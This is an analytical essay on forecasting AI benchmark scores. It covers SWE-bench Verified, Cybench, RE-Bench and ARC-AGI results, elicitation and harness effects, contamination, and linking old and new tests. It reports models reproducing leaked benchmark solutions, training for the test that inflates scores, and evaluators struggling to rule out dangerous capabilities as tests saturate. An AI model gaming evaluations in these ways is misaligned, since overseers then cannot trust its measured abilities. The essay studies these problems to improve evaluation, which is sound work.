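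The close match on the date was partly luck, because the score did not follow the predicted curve in between. In February 2026 the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored 80.8%, 80.6% and 80.0%, and the record hadn't moved since November. In April it rose 13 points to 93.9%. The forecast's curve implied that this rise would take about ten months if the curve started at 55%, and longer if it started at 71.7%. Someone grading the forecast would have found progress slower than predicted in February and faster than predicted in April.

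Other forecasts of 2025 scores on this benchmark were also too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, predicted 85% by mid-2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* puts the best actual score at 74.5%.

On Cybench, the same calculation gives 90% in about May 2027. Claude Mythos Preview solved every challenge on every attempt in April 2026, more than a year earlier. Anthropic used 35 challenges this time instead of 39, but the four omitted challenges can't explain the difference between 82% and 100%, because the model would have scored about 90% even if it had failed all of them.

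The RE-Bench forecast of 0.73 implied that models would reach expert level well after January 2026, but they reached it earlier under both definitions of expert level. The first is beating the median human expert. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* reported in a May 2025 update that OpenAI's o4-mini had done this across five tasks, with a total budget of 32 hours. The second is a score of 1, which means matching the reference solutions. Gemini 3 Pro had done this by November 2025.

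### What caused the errors

Pimpale and colleagues used the same kind of trend, from release date to Elo, for every benchmark. The trend alone can't explain the forecast errors. If it had risen too slowly, all three forecasts would have been too low, but the high-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high. The curves or the elicitation must have contributed.

A forecaster should still allow for error in the trend. Ho and colleagues estimated a yearly gain of 0.55 units, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. If the central estimate predicts that next year's best model will score 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 3, the slowest trend in that interval predicts 43% and the fastest 59%. The uncertainty grows as the forecast extends further ahead. When Ho and colleagues extended the trend by three years and converted it into METR's time horizon, the central estimate was 17 weeks and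 the interval ran from 2.6 to 30 weeks. That interval assumes that the trend stays linear, but growth in the index has since sped up for at least one developer.

The forecast curve for SWE-bench Verified depends on the maximum score set for it. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's problems are faulty, and found that all the models it had run could together solve only 87% of the full set. Many analysts thought scores would level off near that point. A ceiling of 90% would have lowered the forecast from 87% to 78% (0.90 × 87%), closer to the 80.9% that models reached. It would also have ruled out the 93.9% they reached four months later. Whether the benchmark still measures the same thing at such high scores is a separate question.

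The ceiling matters even more when someone uses the curve in reverse, to estimate a capability from a score. A commenter in *Claude Mythos system card preview* converted SWE-bench scores into time horizons and got 6 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 80.8%, and 34.4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The commenter had never published the method because the horizons "could really be anything" if you don't know where the benchmark saturates.

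RE-Bench has the opposite problem, because its scores can go well above 1. Epoch AI calculates a theoretical maximum of about 1.82, and some survey respondents forecast scores higher than that. A curve that levels off near expert performance would never predict a score of 1.27.

Developers also specialise. Claude models tend to beat the SWE-bench Verified scores that Ho and colleagues' index predicts, while Gemini 2.0 Flash fell short. If a single curve is used for all developers, its error will depend on which developer holds the record. In this case a Claude model held the record, which makes its shortfall against the forecast more puzzling.

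Elicitation made the largest difference within the forecasts. The low- and high-elicitation estimates for SWE-bench Verified are 33 points apart. That gap equals about 13 months of progress on the steeper of the two lines above, which is more than any plausible error in the trend over the same period. Later results show similar gaps on other benchmarks, such as Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Google DeepMind lists GPT-5.3-Codex at 64.7% with a standard agent and 77.3% with OpenAI's own.

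The low-elicitation forecasts are harder to grade because developers rarely publish results from a deliberately simple agent. *AI in 2025* gives 74% on SWE-bench for both Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. If simple agents produced those scores, the forecast of 54% was about 20 points too low. Part of the reason may be that newer models need less help. Developers can train a model to use a terminal and check its own work, which agent software used to handle, and this training narrows the gap between low and high elicitation.

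Repeated attempts are another form of elicitation, and they can raise a RE-Bench score substantially. Suppose a model's two-hour attempts at a task average 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.30. If the scores are roughly normal, the best of sixteen attempts will average about 1.03. The same model would look half as good as an expert or slightly better than one, depending on how many attempts the evaluator allows. A forecast of a RE-Bench score means very little unless it states the number and length of the attempts.

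The method also left out reasoning models, which improve their answers by using more computing power during the test. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation behind the study, noted in its summary that some of the authors thought the estimates too conservative for this reason. The estimates were indeed too low for Cybench and RE-Bench. But the high-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, whereas leaving out an improvement should have made it too low. Claude Opus 4.5 scored slightly better on that benchmark without extended thinking, but this doesn't show how much reasoning contributed, because its developers had trained it to reason and that training could help in either mode.

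A forecaster can separate these causes with a few extra runs. Suppose the forecast was 60% and the result is 82%. Putting the new model's actual Elo into the old curve gives 68%, so the trend accounts for 8 points of the miss. Running the new model with the old agent software gives 75%, so the curve accounts for another 7 points and better elicitation for the last 7. The effect of reasoning is spread across all three unless the forecaster also runs the model with a small reasoning budget. The calculation requires a working copy of the old agent, so it makes sense to save one with the forecast.

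Human forecasters made mistakes that extrapolating the trend would have avoided. Epoch AI read explanations from a few dozen of them and found that many who underestimated the Cybench score had not extended the existing trend. Others expected laboratories to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because these would attract scrutiny. On RE-Bench, though, those who forecast 1.2 or more had argued that the tasks give quick feedback and suit reasoning models, information that Elo and release dates don't contain.

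### Baselines that a new forecast should beat

An error of 6 points sounds small, but whether it shows any skill depends on how well an easier method would have done. The usual measure works like R², with the baseline in place of the average:

skill = 1 − (squared error of the forecast / squared error of the baseline)

The simplest baseline assumes that the record will not change. Here are the sizes of the errors, using the high-elicitation forecasts where there are two:

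| Forecast | SWE-bench Verified | Cybench | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change since the end of 2024 | 9.2 points | 47 points | 0.52 |
| Survey median | 7.1 points | 20 points | 0.03 |
| Two-step forecast | 6.1 points | 16 points | 0.40 |

The two-step forecast beat the no-change baseline on all three benchmarks, with skill scores of 0.56, 0.88 and 0.41. Against the survey median, its skill was 0.26 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.36 on Cybench, but extremely negative on RE-Bench, where the survey was almost exactly right. The survey opened about two months before the paper came out, which gave the paper a small advantage. Three results from a single year can't establish which approach is better.

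Not every group of forecasters matched the survey's accuracy on RE-Bench. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, 16 forecasters gave an estimate of 0.933 for the question *Best normalized RE-Bench score at end of 2025* (2024), which was 0.20 too low. A good record also doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts later. Ajeya Cotra finished third in the survey and published new forecasts about software engineering on 14 January 2026. The following month, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that they already seemed much too conservative.

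A forecast of no change is too easy a baseline for a benchmark that is improving quickly. A better baseline extends the past year's average monthly rise in the log-odds of the record score. It needs no intermediate metric, and its predicted rise slows near the ceiling. An S-curve fitted directly to release dates is similar, and is the one-step method that had an error of 0.125 in the backtest. A two-step forecast gains nothing from the intermediate metric unless it is more accurate than a one-step forecast like these. If a survey or forecasting site has covered the same question, its median on the day of the forecast is also worth recording, because nobody can reconstruct it without hindsight once the result is known.

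For the planners, the first step adds a good deal of risk. With a correlation of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 20 points in success rates, their typical error was 8.7 points when they knew the index score. If they can predict the next model's index score only to within half a standard deviation, that adds about 9 points of error, and the total is

√(8.7² + 9²) = 12.5 points

With a forecast of 45%, the chance that the true success rate is below one third rises from 9% to about 18%.

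The planners' next model will give them only one result, which is almost no evidence of whether a method works. They can learn more by backtesting on the fifteen models they already have. They would use the eight oldest to forecast the ninth, then add the ninth to the data to forecast the tenth, and so on to the fifteenth. They could then compare the seven errors with those of two simple rules. One rule assumes the next model will do as well as the best so far, and the other assumes success rates will keep rising at their recent pace. Seven errors from related models are still limited evidence. If the two-step method isn't clearly more accurate, the planners should use one of the simple rules and put a wide interval around its forecast.

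## Checking whether the relationship still holds

The planners can backtest their method on fifteen models, but all of those models are older than the one they need to predict. The line that converts a benchmark score into a success rate reflects how developers trained those models and how evaluators tested them. Anything that changes the score and the success rate by different amounts moves the line.

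| What changed | Benchmark score | Success on real projects | Forecast from the old line | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test items leaked into the training data | Rises | Stays about the same | Too high | Fresh private items |
| The developer trained the model for the test | Rises a lot | Rises a little | Too high | The same skill in a second format |
| The developer adopted a new training method | Changes | Changes by a different amount | Too high or too low | Refitting the line on recent models |
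| Evaluators used better agent software or more computing | Rises | Stays the same, unless real projects get the same help | Too high | A uniform test setup |
| Models reached the benchmark's ceiling | Stops rising | Keeps rising | Too low | Harder items |

### The line can move while the ranking stays the same

Suppose the planners' older models fit this line exactly:

success rate = 0.8 × benchmark score − 26

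Without special preparation, a new model, F, would have scored 70% on the benchmark and completed 30% of the projects. Its developer trains it on thousands of problems in the benchmark's style, which adds 10 points to its benchmark score but only 2 points to its project success rate.

| Model | Benchmark score | Forecast from the old line | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 10% | 10% |
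| B | 55% | 18% | 18% |
| C | 60% | 22% | 22% |
| D | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| E | 77.5% | 36% | 36% |
| F (trained for the test) | 80% | 38% | 32% |

The forecast for F is too high by 0.8 × 10 − 2, or 6 points. Yet the benchmark puts 14 of the 15 pairs of models in the right order, and the Pearson correlation is 0.98, so an analyst who monitored only the correlation would see nothing wrong. The planners would let F try every project first, because the forecast of 38% is above their one-third threshold, although the actual figure of 32% is below it. This mistake wastes only about 20 minutes per project, but a larger shift would waste more.

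If every developer trained for the test in this way, the new models would all fall 6 points below the old line, but the benchmark would still rank them perfectly. The planners could detect the shift by averaging the forecast errors for recent models, but they would need quite a few models. If success rates scatter around the line by 8.7 points, as in the earlier example, the average error for four models has a standard error of 4.4 points, so a shift of 6 points could easily be chance. With nine models, the standard error would fall to 2.9 points.

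With only four, it makes sense to move the line part of the way. Suppose the planners believe that shifts between generations typically have a standard deviation of 5 points. Their best estimate of the shift is then

6 × 5² / (5² + 4.4²) = 3.4 points

METR estimated that merge rates were rising more slowly than SWE-bench scores. We would expect this if developers were training models for the test, but five models were too few to rule out chance.

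### Fresh items need a comparison group

A model that has memorised a benchmark's answers should do worse on new questions of the same kind. But so will every other model if the new questions happen to be harder. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that publishes a series of reasoning tests called ARC-AGI, ran into this problem with its first test, in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* compares scores on published puzzles with scores on puzzles that it keeps mostly private:

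| System | Public puzzles | Semi-private puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt's system | 42% | 43% |
| icecuber, a 2020 competition winner | 39% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 | 21% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% |

Icecuber's 22-point fall could partly reflect harder puzzles rather than fitting to the public ones. ARC Prize says in its testing policy that the semi-private puzzles are harder, and the language models also did worse on them. Icecuber kept 44% of its score and GPT-4o kept 56%, so their declines differ much less in relative terms than in points. Greenblatt's system is a more informative comparison than GPT-4o because its public score was similar to icecuber's and did not fall on the semi-private puzzles.

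Private items also become less private with use. ARC Prize has to send its puzzles to AI companies' servers to test their models, so it requires the companies not to keep the data and publishes a new version of the test roughly once a year. It also watches the gap between public and semi-private scores, because a shrinking gap may mean that the semi-private puzzles have leaked.

Fresh items in the same style will not expose training for the test, because the model has become better at that style. The evaluator needs to test the same skill in a different form. For a benchmark of bug reports from open-source projects, this could mean giving the model complaints from customers or asking it to review someone else's repair. If the benchmark score rose by 10 points and the score on the second form rose by 2, the planners should expect an improvement on their own projects closer to 2 than to 10.

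### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it eighteen months later. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and leaked solutions as the reasons.

OpenAI looked for faulty tests in the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 problems, the tests required specific coding details, such as a function name that the problem description never mentions. In 26, the tests checked for features that the description leaves out. For example, one description covers a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests cover three.

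The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3, and the engineers did not review the other 362. The 82 faulty problems they found make up 16.4% of all 500. Epoch AI gives a lower estimate of 5% to 10%, but its *SWE-bench Verified* page now also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

To check for leaked solutions, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over as many as 15 turns. All three could recall details of some problems or their official solutions. Gemini reproduced a fix, including its line numbers, when GPT-5 gave it little more than the problem's ID. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description doesn't mention, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later release of the software.

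This kind of leak is hard to prevent because a developer could remove every copy of the benchmark from its training data and still leave in the projects' own code and release notes, which contain the answers. Knowing a popular library well is also useful in real work, so some of the advantage is real. But that knowledge won't help with the planners' private code.

The audit shows that most of the problems still separating the best models were flawed. It doesn't quite support OpenAI's conclusion that higher scores no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real software development. It doesn't report how many problems each model had memorised or how many points this added to its score, and it has no measure of real work to compare the scores with.

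Later scores support that narrower conclusion. If the 82 faulty problems were impossible without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6%. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026, so it failed only about 30 of the 500 problems and must have solved at least 50 of the 82. It may have remembered the hidden details or guessed them from each project's conventions, or the audit may have been too strict. Its score on the other 418 problems must be between about 93% and 100%, depending on how many of its failures were among the 82. Removing the faulty problems would therefore make the benchmark fairer but leave little room for better models to score higher.

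OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. Questioning models in the same way revealed some leaks there too, but they were rarer, and no model could reproduce a complete solution.

### The same model at 70% and 100%

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a test made of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and discover what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. Scores depend on how many actions a player needs compared with a human baseline. Frontier models scored under 1% when the test came out in March. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

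Some of the difficulty came from the software that connected the models to the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that ARC Prize's setup discarded a model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The setup also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old messages instead. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

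According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out such settings to keep comparisons between companies fair. By September it was reporting scores both with and without them. Its standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" uses each company's own features for managing memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% and 100%.

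The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the use of the 99.9% figure without this context. Many people compared it with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in July on the standard setup. When both models used that setup, the gain was 55 points instead of 92. That is still a very large rise for two months, but a forecaster who extended the 92-point rise would count the effect of a software change as progress in the model.

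The planners can't convert scores from one setup to the other by subtracting a fixed amount, because the gap varies between models. These are the figures for three models from October and November 2026. The standard scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the adapter score for Fable 5.2 from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not label the setup but must mean the adapter if the standard score is right:

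| Model | Provider adapter | Standard setup | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% | 29.7 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% | 16.5 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% | 47.7 points |

The setup even changes which model ranks first. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Fable 5.2's standard score at 79%, which would still be the highest of the three. ARC Prize tests each model only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

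Reasoning effort and budget are also part of the setup. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% with low reasoning effort and 62.7% with the maximum. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort level, including no reasoning. Each run cost about $17,000 to $50,000, although ARC Prize's testing policy sets a limit of $10,000. Comparing Astra with models tested under that limit therefore requires checking how much their runs cost.

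A forecaster should choose the setup closest to the criterion's conditions and use it for every model. The planners' agent software keeps a record of its earlier work, so the adapter is the closer match. But with the adapter, the top models score nearly the same. The standard setup still separates them, but it partly measures how well they cope with a poor memory. The planners would probably learn most by running all fifteen models on the public games with their own agent software.

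They would still need to watch for leaks. ARC Prize says that the public games are harder than the semi-private ones, so a model should do better on the semi-private set. GPT-5.6 Sol instead scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. The difference is within the 15 points that ARC Prize allows, and there are only 25 public games, so it is only a reason to look more closely at the public scores.

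### Tests that models pass too easily

When models score near a benchmark's ceiling, it can become a poor predictor of scores on another benchmark even though the correlation between the two stays high. This happened with ARC-AGI-2 and its successor, ARC-AGI-3. Among the nineteen models with scores on both in ARC Prize's results from July to November 2026, the rank correlation is 0.89. Yet four models that scored between 89% and 93% on ARC-AGI-2 scored 7.8%, 30.2%, 35.0% and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-3. Differences in setup explain some of this spread, but even on the standard setup the lowest and highest of the four are 42 points apart.

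At one extreme, in July, a model scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. At the other, in October, a model scored 91.3% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-3, or 49.8% with the standard setup. A forecaster using a line fitted in July would have badly underestimated the October model's ARC-AGI-3 score.

A ceiling causes a different problem for evaluators who want to show that a model can't do something dangerous, because they need a test that the model fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how METR could no longer set a useful upper limit on the length of tasks Claude Opus 4.6 could do. METR estimated that the model could do tasks that take people about 12 hours, but the 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could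 move the estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

Some evaluators now argue that they are running out of tests that can rule out dangerous abilities, and expect that by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to. METR has since added much longer tasks, but these quickly become expensive. It pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more. If a model fails all ten tasks of that length, evaluators can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below 26%. To bring that limit below 10%, the model would have to fail about thirty tasks. Timing one person on each would cost at least $240,000, and a better model may be out before those people finish.

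Failures are also weak evidence if the model had a poor setup. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3's games in a setup that threw away its reasoning. That score didn't justify concluding that models of that generation couldn't learn unfamiliar games.

Several proposals use evidence other than ordinary benchmarks. Evaluators can measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, but such experiments take months. They can also ask experts to judge a model's abilities. Anthropic had used automated tests to rule out a certain level of research ability in earlier models, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored too high for those tests to rule it out. Anthropic therefore asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote colleague. They said no, though outsiders may reasonably want more than the opinion of the developer's staff. Outside auditors with access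 to a company's internal information could provide further evidence, as METR has begun to do at Anthropic. Others would use pretraining loss, which has no ceiling like that of benchmark scores but doesn't show which abilities a model has.

Unsolved research problems are a promising kind of test because they have no answers to leak, and a problem that no expert has solved is unlikely to be too easy. Each problem works only once, because its solution becomes public, but evaluators can compare several models by giving them a new batch on the same day. These problems are far from typical work, however, and a model might prove theorems that no human could and still be mediocre at running a long software project.

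The strongest objection to the worry about tests is that failing to rule something out may be the correct result. If a model can do something dangerous, no good test will show that it can't, and the developer needs better safeguards. I would not apply that objection to cases like Opus 4.6's, where an interval of 5 to 66 hours reflects real ignorance.

### Replacing an exhausted benchmark

When a benchmark stops being useful, the planners need to connect its replacement to their old data. They should run both tests on the same group of models, with the same setup, while the old test still separates some of them. Since scores bunch together near 0% and 100%, it is better to convert them to log-odds before comparing them. The simplest link then matches the averages and the spreads:

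new score = new average + (new SD / old SD) × (old score − old average)

Suppose eight models average 1.5 in log-odds on the old test (82%), with a standard deviation of 0.8, and −1.0 on the new test (27%), with a standard deviation of 1.0. An older model that scored 60% on the old test has log-odds of 0.41, and its equivalent on the new test is

−1.0 + (1.0 / 0.8) × (0.41 − 1.5) = −2.4

or about 9%. The planners can now place that model on the new scale without running it again, and so keep a longer trend for their forecasts.

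The link is rough because it is based on only eight models. If the two tests correlate at 0.9 and the log-odds are roughly normally distributed, the 95% interval for that 9% runs from about 5% to 14%. The interval widens for models that are much weaker or stronger than the eight. The link fails if leaked answers have raised scores on the old test, because it carries the inflated scores over to the new scale.

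Two tests may both give useful scores for only a short time. Of the nineteen models with scores on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, only four scored between 10% and 90% on the newer test. Most of the others scored near the bottom or the top, where scores give little information about how the two scales relate. Developers make the scales harder to link when they stop reporting an old benchmark as soon as they adopt a new one. Forecasters can make up for some of the missing scores by running both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro on open models.

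A change in testing software can cause a less visible break. Epoch AI reports that it significantly upgraded its agent software for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, so scores from before and after that month may differ even for the same model. Rerunning a few old models with the new software would show the size of the difference, and the same formula can link the two sets of scores.

Even when two tests are linked, the new one may not predict project results as well as the old one. Both might measure general programming skill, for instance, while only the old one also tests the ability to follow long instructions, which matters on the planners' projects. The planners therefore have to calculate the new test's validity coefficient from project results, but they can reuse the 3,000 hours of reviews they already have. They only need to run the new test on the same fifteen models, if the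 developers still offer them, and compare its forecasts with the old test's on held-out model families.

This comparison is evidence only of concurrent validity, so the planners should also record a forecast from each test before the next model attempts any projects. They can keep running the old test alongside the new one for a few releases, which takes little work compared with the reviews. If the two forecasts diverge, the planners can use the project results to see which test's relationship to project performance has changed.
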